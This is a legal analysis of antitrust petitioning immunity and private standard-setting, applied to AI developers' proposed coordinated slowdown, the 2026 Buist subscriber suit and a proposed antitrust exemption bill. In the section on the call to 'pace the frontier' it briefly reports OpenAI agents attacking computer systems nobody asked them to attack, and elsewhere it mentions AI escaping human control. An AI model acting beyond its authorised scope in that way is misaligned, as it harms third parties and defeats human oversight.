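The Third Circuit based this part of its decision on state action immunity. It thought the states had used the ABA's list to help make their own decisions and had not delegated anything, so it did not require the usual proof of state authorisation and supervision. The court relied on the states' power to depart from the list and did not ask how carefully each state had examined the ABA's reasons. By that reasoning, a legislature that enacts an AI safety code after a short hearing has still made its own decision.

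State regulators showed much more independence in a dispute over septic systems. NSF International, a private standards organisation, publishes Standard 40 for household wastewater treatment, which at least 37 states have written into their regulations. The committee that oversees the standard includes NSF staff, state regulators, manufacturers and consumers. Most certified systems clean the water with aeration devices inside the tank. Geomatrix sold a system that cleans it in the sandy ground outside, and received its Standard 40 certificate in July 2014.

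Geomatrix alleged that NSF and competing manufacturers then conspired to undermine the certificate. In 2017 an NSF employee proposed moving ground-based systems into a separate standard. Competitors allegedly dominated the committee's discussions, called the systems "uncontained", falsely claimed that they clogged, and proposed straw polls weighted in favour of their own products. NSF had not removed the systems from Standard 40 when the case was decided, but Geomatrix found it increasingly hard to get state regulators' approval. In 2018 it gave up its certificate, saying that it did not know which states, if any, would allow its product.

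In *Geomatrix, LLC v. NSF International* (2023), the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit. The court first asked what harm Geomatrix had suffered, and then whether government action or private conduct was its proximate cause, meaning the cause close enough to the harm to carry legal responsibility. If government action was the cause, the antitrust claim fails. If private conduct was, the court asks whether the harm was incidental to a valid effort to influence government. Geomatrix's claim failed at the second question. Its product still qualified under Standard 40, so regulators who refused to approve it were making their own decisions rather than following the standard.

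The hardest case for a defendant would be a law that gives a private standard legal force as soon as the private body publishes it. Drug testing comes close, because federal law requires drugs to meet the applicable standards of the United States Pharmacopeial Convention (USP), a private organisation. None of the five rulings depends on automatic adoption of this kind. But the Third Circuit excused the ABA from proving state authorisation and supervision only because it saw no delegation. If a state had delegated its decision to a private body, the body might have to prove both.

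### Customers who turn away on their own

The Massachusetts school also complained of a loss that did not depend on the bar exam. It said the ABA had spent years presenting accreditation as the one reliable mark of a good law school, so that lacking it carried a stigma. The Third Circuit thought the school had enough evidence of such a campaign to create a genuine factual dispute, but still held the ABA immune.

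From the 1920s until about the mid-1970s, the ABA lobbied states to admit only graduates of accredited schools. It still sent states its accreditation decisions and wanted them to keep relying on those decisions. The court regarded the ABA's public defence of its standards as an indirect way of petitioning states to keep doing so. Any prestige the school lost was incidental to that effort, like the truckers' lost goodwill in *Noerr*. The ABA would have lost its immunity if it had directly tried to persuade people not to deal with the school, but the court found no evidence that it had. ABA members were free to hire the school's graduates and to teach there.

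This is a generous view of petitioning. It let the ABA rely on a campaign that had succeeded some 20 years earlier, and almost any standard-setting body could claim the same protection by sending regulators each new edition of its standard. The court distinguished *Allied Tube* because the conduct there was different. Manufacturers, distributors and buyers had effectively agreed not to trade in the excluded product, whereas the ABA was a professional body justifying its decisions. AI developers that vote on a test for one another's models would look more like the companies in *Allied Tube*.

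Geomatrix's claim of reputational harm had a similar problem. The Sixth Circuit accepted that the alleged campaign had caused some harm of this kind and had probably tilted the standard-setting process against the company. It treated that harm as incidental because, as it read the complaint, the main injury came from the regulators. It wrote that the result might be different for a company that did not need regulators' approval and whose injury came solely from the marketplace. Geomatrix had not explained how any consumer's purchasing decision had changed. At oral argument, its lawyers said NSF had packed the committees, which would have brought the case closer to *Allied Tube*, but the complaint did not allege this.

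A plaintiff therefore needs customers who were legally free to buy its product and refused because of the private standard. Some of these customers may be in states that later enacted the standard. A buyer who drops a product when an industry body publishes its code, a year before the legislature acts, is not obeying a statute. *What encompasses petitioning?*, a chapter in a legal handbook on the doctrine, says that the immunity does not retroactively cover anticompetitive conduct that came before the government's approval.

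### Who enforces the standard

The Massachusetts school's last complaint concerned rules that the ABA enforced itself. Accredited schools could not accept transfer credits from unaccredited schools or admit those schools' graduates to advanced programmes. The Massachusetts school called this a boycott and also alleged that the accreditation standards fixed professors' salaries. The Third Circuit held that the ABA had no immunity for enforcing these rules, because although the states used the results of accreditation, none had explicitly approved or supervised the process.

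The school still lost, because it could not show that the rules had hurt it. If accredited schools had to pay their professors more, an unaccredited school should have had a cost advantage. The school argued that the salary standards had raised the market price of law professors, but it hired people who had not taught at accredited schools. It had also discouraged its own students from transferring. The denial of accreditation had driven students away, but the ABA was immune for that, so the school could recover only by proving an injury from the enforcement alone.

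Enforcement mattered more in a dispute over enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Amphastar and Sandoz sold competing generic versions, and Momenta worked as Sandoz's laboratory. In 2007 the USP began developing a standard test for the drug. A Momenta employee sat on the USP's panels, and Sandoz took part in the discussions. USP rules required participants to disclose conflicts of interest, including patent rights.

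Amphastar alleged that the two companies hid a pending Momenta patent application that might cover the proposed test. Meanwhile, they complained to the USP that Aventis, which made the original brand, had a pending application of its own. The USP persuaded Aventis to let its application lapse and adopted the test in December 2009. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then required Amphastar to use it. Two days after the FDA approved Amphastar's drug in September 2011, Momenta and Sandoz sued for patent infringement. They obtained court orders that kept the drug off the market for about three months, until another appeals court suspended the injunction, which it later overturned.

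Amphastar sued under antitrust law for the profits it had lost in those months. The trial judge dismissed the suit because he thought the injuries came from the FDA's adoption of the test. He accepted that the immunity would not cover harm from conduct before the USP, so he divided the injury by its source, much as the Ninth Circuit had. The Federal Trade Commission asked the appeals court to reverse him but took no position on who should ultimately win. It pointed out that neither company had petitioned the FDA about the test. In its view, *Allied Tube* did not protect deception before a private body just because a government later adopted the result.

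In *Amphastar Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. Momenta Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2017), the First Circuit reversed the dismissal of Amphastar's antitrust suit. The two defendants had not based their defence on the FDA's role, and on appeal they declined to claim immunity for their conduct at the USP. They argued instead that their patent suit was protected petitioning, so Amphastar could not collect damages for the injunction that suit produced.

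Chief Judge Howard answered that this confused the antitrust violation with the damage it caused. The patent suit could not be the violation, but if the earlier deception of the USP was, the damages could include losses inflicted through the suit. Amphastar would need to show only that the deception was a "material cause" of its loss. If it succeeded, Momenta and Sandoz could owe the full amount.

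### Where the appeals courts disagree

It is not immediately obvious why Joor should owe nothing while Momenta and Sandoz faced liability for everything. In both cases, a company allegedly misled a private body, and public officials then applied the resulting rule to a competitor. One possible distinction is that fire chiefs decided whether to issue each permit, whereas Momenta and Sandoz themselves went to court to exploit the test the USP had adopted. Neither appeals court drew this distinction, and it does not fully explain the different outcomes, because a judge who grants an injunction is also a public official making a decision.

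The First Circuit left an important question open, which narrows the conflict. It noted in a footnote that, under a separate line of cases, a government's own act cannot be the basis of antitrust liability. Momenta and Sandoz had not developed that argument, so the court did not rule on it. The court also did not decide whether Amphastar had stated a valid antitrust claim, and it sent questions such as causation back to the trial judge. A defendant that developed the argument could still win in the First Circuit on the same facts. For now, though, a plaintiff there has a stronger position than one in the Ninth Circuit when deceit before a private body led to a public rule.

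The circuits also differ on losses caused partly by the law and partly by the private standard. The Ninth Circuit treated the marketplace effect mainly as a matter of proof. Sessions could have pursued a claim for lost customers if it had identified any in places that still allowed lining, and Joor would then have had to show that it had made a valid effort to influence government. The Third Circuit extended immunity to a marketplace loss even though the plaintiff had enough evidence to dispute the issue at trial. The Sixth Circuit looked for the principal harm and applied immunity to the smaller one as well, so a company can lose its whole claim because most of its injury came from regulators.

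That last approach is hard to reconcile with *Allied Tube*, where Brennan accepted that the marketplace effect was mostly incidental to an effort to influence legislation and still denied immunity. The best defence of the Sixth Circuit is that NSF had not adopted anything against Geomatrix, so there was no new standard that could do harm on its own. A developer that an industry body had voted to exclude would have a stronger case, even in that circuit.

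If a legislature copies a published safety code that nobody asked it to adopt, there is no petitioning to protect. The Federal Trade Commission raised this objection in Amphastar's case. The code's drafters would have to rely instead on the principle behind state action immunity, that a restraint imposed by a valid law does not violate the Sherman Act. The Third Circuit relied on that principle for the bar rules, and *Noerr* started from it, so the drafters would probably not be liable for the law's effects.

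### Dividing a $30 million loss

Suppose several AI developers vote to adopt an industry safety code that a small developer's model does not meet. Some states enact the code, which makes it illegal to sell the model there, and the small developer loses $20 million in profits in those states. It loses another $10 million in states with no such law, because insurers will not cover businesses that use the model and corporate buyers cancel their contracts.

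The developer must first prove that the vote was an unreasonable restraint of trade. If it does, the usual division excludes the $20 million loss, because the legislatures caused it, and leaves $10 million recoverable. The court triples only that $10 million, to $30 million, and adds the developer's legal costs. The $30 million equals the developer's total loss only by coincidence. If the statutes had caused $25 million of that loss and the marketplace $5 million, the tripled amount would have been $15 million.

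Every $1 million in losses that the defendants can attribute to the statutes saves them $3 million, so they would go through the $10 million customer by customer. Perhaps $4 million was lost because national companies that also operate in the states with the law banned the model everywhere to keep a single policy. The defendants would say that the statutes caused those cancellations, and the developer would reply that no statute applied to the purchases. If the defendants won this point, the award would fall to $18 million. If they also showed that another $1 million was lost because customers switched to a cheaper model, it would fall to $15 million.

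The AI companies would then argue that the rest of the harm was incidental to their campaign for legislation and that they owed nothing. The rulings on the law school and the septic system would support them. The developer would rely on *Allied Tube*, in which the defendants had also voted to exclude a competitor's product from a private code.

The developer would try to attribute more of its losses to the private code. Suppose it lost $3 million of the $20 million before the statutes took effect, when buyers had only the private code to go by. If it could still recover the whole $10 million as well, its recoverable losses would be $13 million, which would triple to an award of $39 million. If the defendants had deceived the industry body, the developer could cite the First Circuit and claim the full $30 million, or $90 million after tripling. The defendants would surely then raise the argument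 about government action that Momenta and Sandoz had neglected.

State law may not provide a remedy for the part of the harm caused by the statutes. The Ninth Circuit predicted that California's courts would reject Sessions's claim for interference with its business, for much the same reasons its antitrust claim failed. The Sixth Circuit majority likewise thought that Michigan would extend the immunity to fraud and interference claims. Judge Murphy disagreed because he read *Noerr* as a rule about antitrust law only, but he would have dismissed those claims on other grounds.

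Much would depend on the documents. The developer would want a memo in which an insurer gave the private code as its reason for refusing cover, cancellation letters dated before any state acted, and sales figures from states that never enacted the code. It should also separate the losses caused by the private code from those caused by the law from the start, because Geomatrix's case ended on the wording of its complaint. Written statements from customers worried about "regulatory uncertainty" would help the defendants much more than the developer.

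## Does asking for a law protect an agreement made before it passes?

Competitors may jointly ask a government for a rule that will bind them all. If they also agree to follow the rule before any government has adopted it, petitioning immunity generally does not cover that agreement, because the agreement takes effect whatever officials decide about the request.

Suppose several AI developers agree on 1 March to hold back every new model for 90 days of testing. On 1 April they jointly ask Congress to make the wait compulsory, and it passes a statute that takes effect the following January. The developers are immune for making the request and for the harm the statute causes. But from March to December only their agreement delayed the models, and a customer harmed in those ten months could sue over that agreement. The developers could have avoided this by agreeing only on what to ask Congress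 for, leaving each company free to release its models in the meantime.

### Fixed prices, idle plants and a lawyers' strike

In *Allied Tube*, Justice Brennan gave two examples of agreements that a sincere wish to influence government should not protect. The first was an agreement among competitors to fix a price that they plan to propose to a regulator. He cited a 1945 decision that let the state of Georgia sue railroads for agreeing on freight rates, even though a federal commission regulated those rates. Because the courts would not protect such agreements, Congress in 1948 exempted railroad rate agreements that the commission had approved.

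In an example closer to the AI case, Brennan wrote that if sincerity were enough, companies could jointly cut their output and claim immunity because they wanted to "dramatize the plight of their industry" and prompt legislation. AI developers that jointly slowed their releases to show Congress how worried they were would be doing much the same.

Two years later the Supreme Court decided a real dispute about such tactics, *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About 100 private lawyers did most of the court-appointed defence work for poor defendants in Washington, D.C. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it, rates set in 1970. Lobbying for a raise had failed. In August 1983 the lawyers agreed to take no new cases after 6 September unless the city paid them substantially more, and about 90% kept to the agreement. Within ten days the officials who ran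 the criminal courts thought the system was close to collapse. The city council soon raised the rate to $35 for all work.

The lawyers argued that *Noerr* protected them because they had wanted legislation and got it, but all nine justices rejected this. Justice John Paul Stevens explained that in *Noerr* the restraint would have come from the law the railroads were asking for. The defence lawyers restrained trade themselves to get a law, and the law ended the restraint. While it lasted, their boycott would have had the same effect on competition even if the council had never acted.

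Stevens's reasoning suggests a practical test, which is whether an agreement would still have any effect if the legislature rejected the proposed law. An agreement to hold back models would still keep them from being released, while one only to lobby would have no further effect.

The Court was willing to assume that the lawyers' old rates were unreasonably low and that better pay produced better representation for the poor, but a majority of six still held the boycott per se illegal. The other three justices would not have condemned it automatically, because it was also a form of political expression. Stevens did not question the lawyers' right to lobby the city and publicise their case, and developers campaigning for a safety law would have the same right.

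### When a government signs the agreement

The answer is less clear when the agreement is with a government. In 1998 the largest cigarette makers settled with 46 states over the cost of treating smokers, promising to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years. Smaller makers could join later and owed nothing unless they grew well beyond their existing market share. A wholesaler, A.D. Bedell, alleged that these terms discouraged anyone from competing for sales and let the large makers raise prices together.

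In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Co. v. Philip Morris Inc.* (2001), the Third Circuit agreed that these allegations described an antitrust violation but held the companies immune, because it regarded negotiating a settlement with the states as a form of petitioning. It refused them state action immunity because the states did not supervise the prices that followed. The petitioning immunity therefore covered commercial terms that no legislature had written and no official supervised.

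AI developers could try to rely on *Bedell* if they negotiated limits on their models with a government that then signed the deal. This would be much harder if they made the deal among themselves and told the government about it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus gasoline to support its price argued that federal officials had known of the programme and approved. The Supreme Court held that such approval would not have made them immune, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain immunity and they had not followed that procedure.

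A lawsuit between private companies doesn't necessarily protect the deal that ends it, either. In 1993 the drug maker Zeneca paid its generic rival Barr $21 million to settle a patent fight over tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, after a trial judge had ruled the patent invalid. Barr agreed to sell Zeneca's version of the drug instead of making its own. No public body was a party to the settlement. In *In re Tamoxifen Citrate Antitrust Litigation* (2006), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the dismissal of a suit by buyers of the drug, mainly because it thought the settlement restrained no more competition than the patent did. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in 2013 and held that courts should judge such settlements under the rule of reason.

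### The call to "pace the frontier"

These rules became urgent for AI companies in 2026. In June Anthropic published an essay about AI systems that build their own successors, in which it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against an agreement with them to do so.

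On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose to halt training.

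Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested that the US government could "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

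The other companies' leaders answered the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path and linked it to the standards body he had proposed that summer. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and committed his company to the first step. He said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

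### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal trial court for Northern California. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, identifies the case as *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, No. 3:26-cv-10693. The four want to represent everyone in the country who pays for these services. Their single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act, is that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They ask for triple damages and an injunction.

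The plaintiffs' lawyers drafted the claim to avoid petitioning immunity. Fortune reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or any agency for regulation, or to their asking for an antitrust exemption. They also do not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, shares those fears and says that AI could escape human control and kill everyone if profit-making companies are left to govern it by private agreement.

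These concessions remove the companies' easiest defence. If the subscribers had complained about lobbying for a slowdown law, *Noerr* would probably have ended the case at the start. Instead, they attribute the harm to what the companies promised one another. No government has ordered the slowdown, so the companies cannot credibly blame a statute for it. They could argue that any effect on subscribers is incidental to a campaign for legislation, as the truckers' lost goodwill was. That argument would work for an essay that put customers off, but a promise to release models more slowly would be like the lawyers' boycott.

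The subscribers still want to use the request for a waiver as evidence. They point out that Amodei said coordination would need a waiver and that nobody granted one. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes this sequence as central to the case. The subscribers argue that the companies knew their coordination was legally risky and went ahead anyway.

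A judge could admit this evidence under the footnote in *Pennington* that allows lobbying to be used to show the purpose of other conduct. But it is weaker than the subscribers suggest, because a person who asks for permission may be planning to wait for it, and Amodei's words suggest that he thought the riskier discussions had yet to begin. Treating the request as an admission would also penalise companies for asking government a question that the immunity is meant to protect. Lehane's confirmation is more useful to the plaintiffs because it concerns what the companies were doing.

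When Levine last updated his account, on 3 October 2026, the plaintiffs had served all four companies but none had responded, so no company had pleaded petitioning immunity and no judge had ruled on it. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' on 15 October. Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

### Did the companies agree to anything?

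The companies' best defence may be that they made no agreement, in which case they would not need immunity. Section 1 requires a commitment to act together, and since *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) a plaintiff has had to allege more than similar behaviour by rivals; the facts alleged must plausibly suggest such a commitment. People who say they agree with an essay are usually just sharing its opinion, and Musk's "Dario is right" contains no promise. Altman promised to let in outside evaluators, but that does not by itself limit how fast OpenAI improves its models. He meant to provide "confidence" without waiting for an exemption, and the evaluators alone could provide it.

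Amodei's proposal also gave no date, rate of progress or penalty for companies that didn't comply, all of which a cartel would need to settle. He addressed governments as well as rivals, and appeals to the public for new laws have been protected since *Noerr*, even when competitors make them together.

The subscribers answer that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public. The Sherman Act doesn't require a conspiracy to be secret, and the lawyers in Washington had announced theirs. The subscribers can also quote Amodei's argument that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. An agreement that they all slow down removes that risk, and competition authorities have long worried about agreements that do this.

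In July 2026, according to Levine, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement that each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work. The subscribers also allege that company representatives met regularly in private after that. They can argue that companies under such pressure would slow down only with assurances from the others.

So far the meetings matter more than the posts, but people outside the companies know little about what happened in them. Stan found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes in the complaint. The same three companies were planning a self-regulatory body that September, which could explain several weeks of joint work even if they made no deal on pace. If the subscribers get past a motion to dismiss, they can demand the group's records. A note in which the companies compared release dates would help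 their case more than all the public statements combined. Their case against Musk's company, SpaceXAI, looks the weakest, because the main evidence against it is a three-word post and Lehane named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind as OpenAI's partners.

### If there was an agreement

An agreement to slow down is harder to defend than a shared safety test. Developers that use the same test can still compete to pass it first, but a limit on the rate of progress restricts competition directly. Felstead warns that a court might treat a coordinated pause as a plain agreement among competitors to restrict output. Such agreements are normally per se illegal, and he quotes the Supreme Court saying so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football. The Court still applied the rule of reason there, because college teams cannot offer a league without some agreement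 among themselves. An AI company can build and sell a model without its rivals' help, so it would need some other reason to escape the per se rule.

The antitrust risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notified developers stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the danger has been investigated and reduced to an agreed level. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal contract to stop carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each developer and a common auditor fall between the two, because one company's failed test would still halt another company's product.

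Felstead points out that a pause works better if the companies make firm commitments, notify each other, check compliance and punish defectors, but that each of these measures would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

Even the rule of reason might not let the companies argue that the slowdown made people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected that defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more open to the safety argument from AI developers, since the people at risk from a catastrophe are mostly not their customers and have no part in the bargain. The developers would do better to argue that their safety measures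 help competition, for instance because a common test lets buyers trust and compare models. That argument is harder to make for a plain limit on the speed of development.

The subscribers would also have difficulty proving damages. They say they pay the same monthly price for products that are improving more slowly than they would have with competition, which they call a quality-adjusted overcharge. They concede that the slowdown has not yet shown up in any product, because developing a model takes months. To calculate damages, an expert would have to estimate how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged deal. An injunction is a more realistic aim because the subscribers would need to show only a threatened loss.

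### The fight over an exemption

The developers could avoid most of this if Congress exempted them from the antitrust laws. Asking for an exemption is petitioning, so they may do it jointly, whatever their motives. But the request does not exempt them while Congress considers it.

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would let companies share information about serious AI risks, including help with building weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over a model. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not have to wait for the department's approval, and the notice would be exempt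 from public disclosure.

The bill's main safeguard is a test of purpose. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other aim. Under *Noerr*, by contrast, lobbying is protected even if its purpose is to harm competitors. A plaintiff would surely quote Amodei's phrase about commercial advantage against a company that claimed the exemption. The Attorney General could also stop an agreement by showing that it was likely to increase the overall risk. A pause might do so, for example, if it let a less careful developer catch up.

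The bill expressly provides that its protection for sharing information does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts, but it has no matching sentence for agreements to delay or limit AI. A court could probably reach the same result through the purpose test, but a shut-out rival would prefer an explicit provision. Because the companies must give notice before they start, the bill would not protect any agreement they had already made in September 2026.

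Senators had been working on an exemption before Amodei's essay. They had secured a narrow one in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). That exemption had not become law when the subscribers sued, and they stress in their complaint that Congress has enacted no exemption. If the Schiff-Banks bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

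The executive branch has been hostile. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later called the companies' efforts "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their position from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). President Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation and spoken of a "conspiracy" to limit the technology. From the other end of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

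Ferguson has a point about the companies' interests, but a company can consistently ask for both regulation and permission to coordinate. Regulation takes time, and a developer that really feared its next model might want to coordinate with others until a law passed. A stronger objection is that such permission would let the companies set the limits themselves, without requiring anyone to represent customers or smaller developers.

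In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. Most opposed a special exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the Justice Department or the FTC, perhaps as formal letters about particular proposals. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that agencies would start weighing lost competition against safety benefits, which they lack the expertise to do and which the engineers' case arguably forbids. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument about waivers suggests.

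Guidance would help with information sharing and common tests, but an agency's promise binds only that agency, a limit that talk of a "waiver" tends to obscure. A letter from the Justice Department would therefore not have prevented *Buist*. Only Congress could have done that, by passing an exemption or ordering developers to slow down. Felstead considers a binding order the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring.

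Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait can be correct for some work and badly wrong for other work. OpenAI can admit evaluators, publish its safety tests and campaign for a law without anyone's permission. It could also join a joint testing project and have a reasonable chance of defending it if challenged. If he meant that OpenAI could agree with Anthropic and Google on the pace of development before Congress acted, he was taking a serious legal risk, and the immunity would not reduce it.

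### Slowing down alone

In late November Anthropic announced its own delay, putting off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's measures as "voluntary and unilateral" and presented them as first steps towards a law he wanted Congress to pass. The law would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

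The call for legislation in that announcement is immune because it is petitioning. The delay is not immune, but if Anthropic really decided on it alone, it does not violate section 1, which requires an agreement. The delay may harm Anthropic's customers as much as an agreed one would, but they can still buy from a rival that has not slowed down.

Calling the delay unilateral would not stop the subscribers from arguing that Anthropic was carrying out its side of the September bargain. They would look for signs that Anthropic had told OpenAI or Google about the delay in advance or made it conditional on their delaying too. Anthropic would want records showing that it chose the six weeks for its own reasons and would have waited regardless of what the others did.

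## When does fake or false petitioning lose protection?

A company can lose petitioning immunity even if all it did was petition the government. Under the sham exception, it has no protection if it was not genuinely trying to obtain government action. Some courts also recognise a misrepresentation exception, which removes immunity for deliberate falsehoods to certain government bodies, even if the company did want the action it sought. The Supreme Court has defined the sham exception in some detail, but it has never decided whether the misrepresentation exception exists and declined a chance to do so in October 2025.

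### The truckers who opposed everything

The sham exception comes from Justice Black's remark in *Noerr* about campaigns that only pretend to seek a law. The railroads' campaign in that case was not a sham, because they wanted the governor to veto a bill, and he did.

The Supreme Court first applied the exception 11 years later, in a dispute between trucking companies in California, which needed official permission to acquire, transfer or register the right to operate. One group alleged that a rival group had agreed to oppose almost every application, "with or without probable cause and regardless of the merits", and to pursue its objections through rehearings and appeals. The rival group allegedly paid for this from a trust fund, to which each member contributed monthly in proportion to its gross income, and publicised the programme, so potential applicants knew to expect opposition.

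In *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), Justice William Douglas extended immunity to petitions before agencies and courts, but held that it would not cover the defendants' conduct if the allegations against them were true. A single baseless claim may go unnoticed, he wrote, but "a pattern of baseless, repetitive claims" may show that a company has abused the process. He conceded that the line might be hard to draw. The case went back for trial.

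Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed that there should be a trial but thought Douglas had retreated from *Noerr*. Stewart thought competitors could jointly oppose as many applications as they liked if they wanted the agency to reject those applications. He would have denied immunity only if their real intent was to discourage rivals from applying. The Court later moved close to his position.

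### Using the process as a weapon

It did so in a dispute over billboards in Columbia, South Carolina. Columbia Outdoor Advertising (COA) controlled more than 95% of the local market when a newcomer, Omni, began putting up billboards. COA, whose owners were friendly with city officials, lobbied for zoning ordinances that restricted new billboards, and the city council passed them. Omni sued COA and the city and won a jury verdict.

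In *Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city and Columbia Outdoor Advertising (COA), a billboard company, were both immune from antitrust liability for ordinances restricting new billboards. Justice Scalia's opinion explained that a sham uses "the governmental process—as opposed to the outcome of that process" as a weapon against a competitor. His example was a company that files frivolous objections to a rival's licence application, expecting only to cause the rival expense and delay, not to have the licence refused. COA's lobbying was not a sham because COA meant to hurt its competitor Omni through the ordinances themselves.

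Omni also complained that COA had denied it a fair hearing before the city. Scalia answered that every lobbyist tries to get the other side ignored, and that such tactics may be improper or even unlawful but don't turn a real request into a sham. He wrote that COA's lobbying was "if anything more in earnest than it should have been".

He also refused to create another exception for companies that conspire with officials. Officials often agree to do what some group of citizens asks, so almost any successful lobbying could look like a conspiracy. An exception limited to bribery and other crimes would have little to do with competition, and other statutes already punish those crimes.

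### The hotel with the videodiscs

Two years later the Court gave the sham exception its present form. La Mancha, a resort hotel in Palm Springs, rented guests videodiscs from a library of more than 200 films to watch in their rooms. It also hoped to sell disc players to other hotels. In 1983, Columbia Pictures and seven other studios sued the hotel's operators for copyright infringement. Columbia had a competing business licensing films to hotels through a cable system.

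The studios lost the copyright case because the courts held that playing a disc in a hotel room was not a public performance. The hotel's operators then pursued an antitrust claim, arguing that the lawsuit had been a sham because the studios never honestly believed they would win. The courts refused the operators' request for evidence about the studios' motives.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993), Justice Clarence Thomas upheld that refusal and set out a two-part test. First, the lawsuit must be "objectively baseless", which means that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to succeed. A court may consider why the company sued only if the lawsuit is baseless. It then asks whether the company was trying to interfere directly with a competitor's business through the process itself, as Scalia had described.

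The studios' suit was not baseless, because copyright law on rented films was unsettled and the studios might have won in two other federal circuits. A winning suit is by definition not a sham, and Thomas warned judges not to assume that a suit was unreasonable because it failed. A company that proves both parts of the test removes its opponent's immunity, but it must still prove an antitrust violation.

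The order of the two parts helps defendants a great deal, because a company's emails about its motives, however damaging, do not matter until its rival has shown that the lawsuit was hopeless. Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice O'Connor, agreed with the result but worried about suits that are sound and still abusive, such as a claim worth so little that a company would sue only to burden a competitor with the cost. The federal appeals court in Chicago had dealt with such suits by asking whether the likely winnings would repay the expense, but Thomas rejected that approach. His test protects a large AI developer that spends $2 million on a sound contract claim worth $10,000 in order to occupy a start-up's engineers for a year.

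### One lawsuit or twenty?

Justice Thomas's opinion dealt with a single lawsuit, while Justice Douglas's dealt with companies that filed objections without caring whether any of them had merit. Lower courts disagree about which approach applies to a series of petitions.

In 1994 the Ninth Circuit kept both tests. It applies Thomas's to a single lawsuit and Douglas's to a series, where it asks whether the petitioner filed as a matter of policy, regardless of merit. In the 1994 case, unions had brought 29 actions against a steel company's building contractor and others. Fifteen had succeeded, so the court found it hard to believe that the unions had filed indiscriminately. According to Patel, the Second, Third, Fourth and Tenth Circuits take the same approach. The First and Seventh Circuits apply Thomas's two-part test to every petition in a series.

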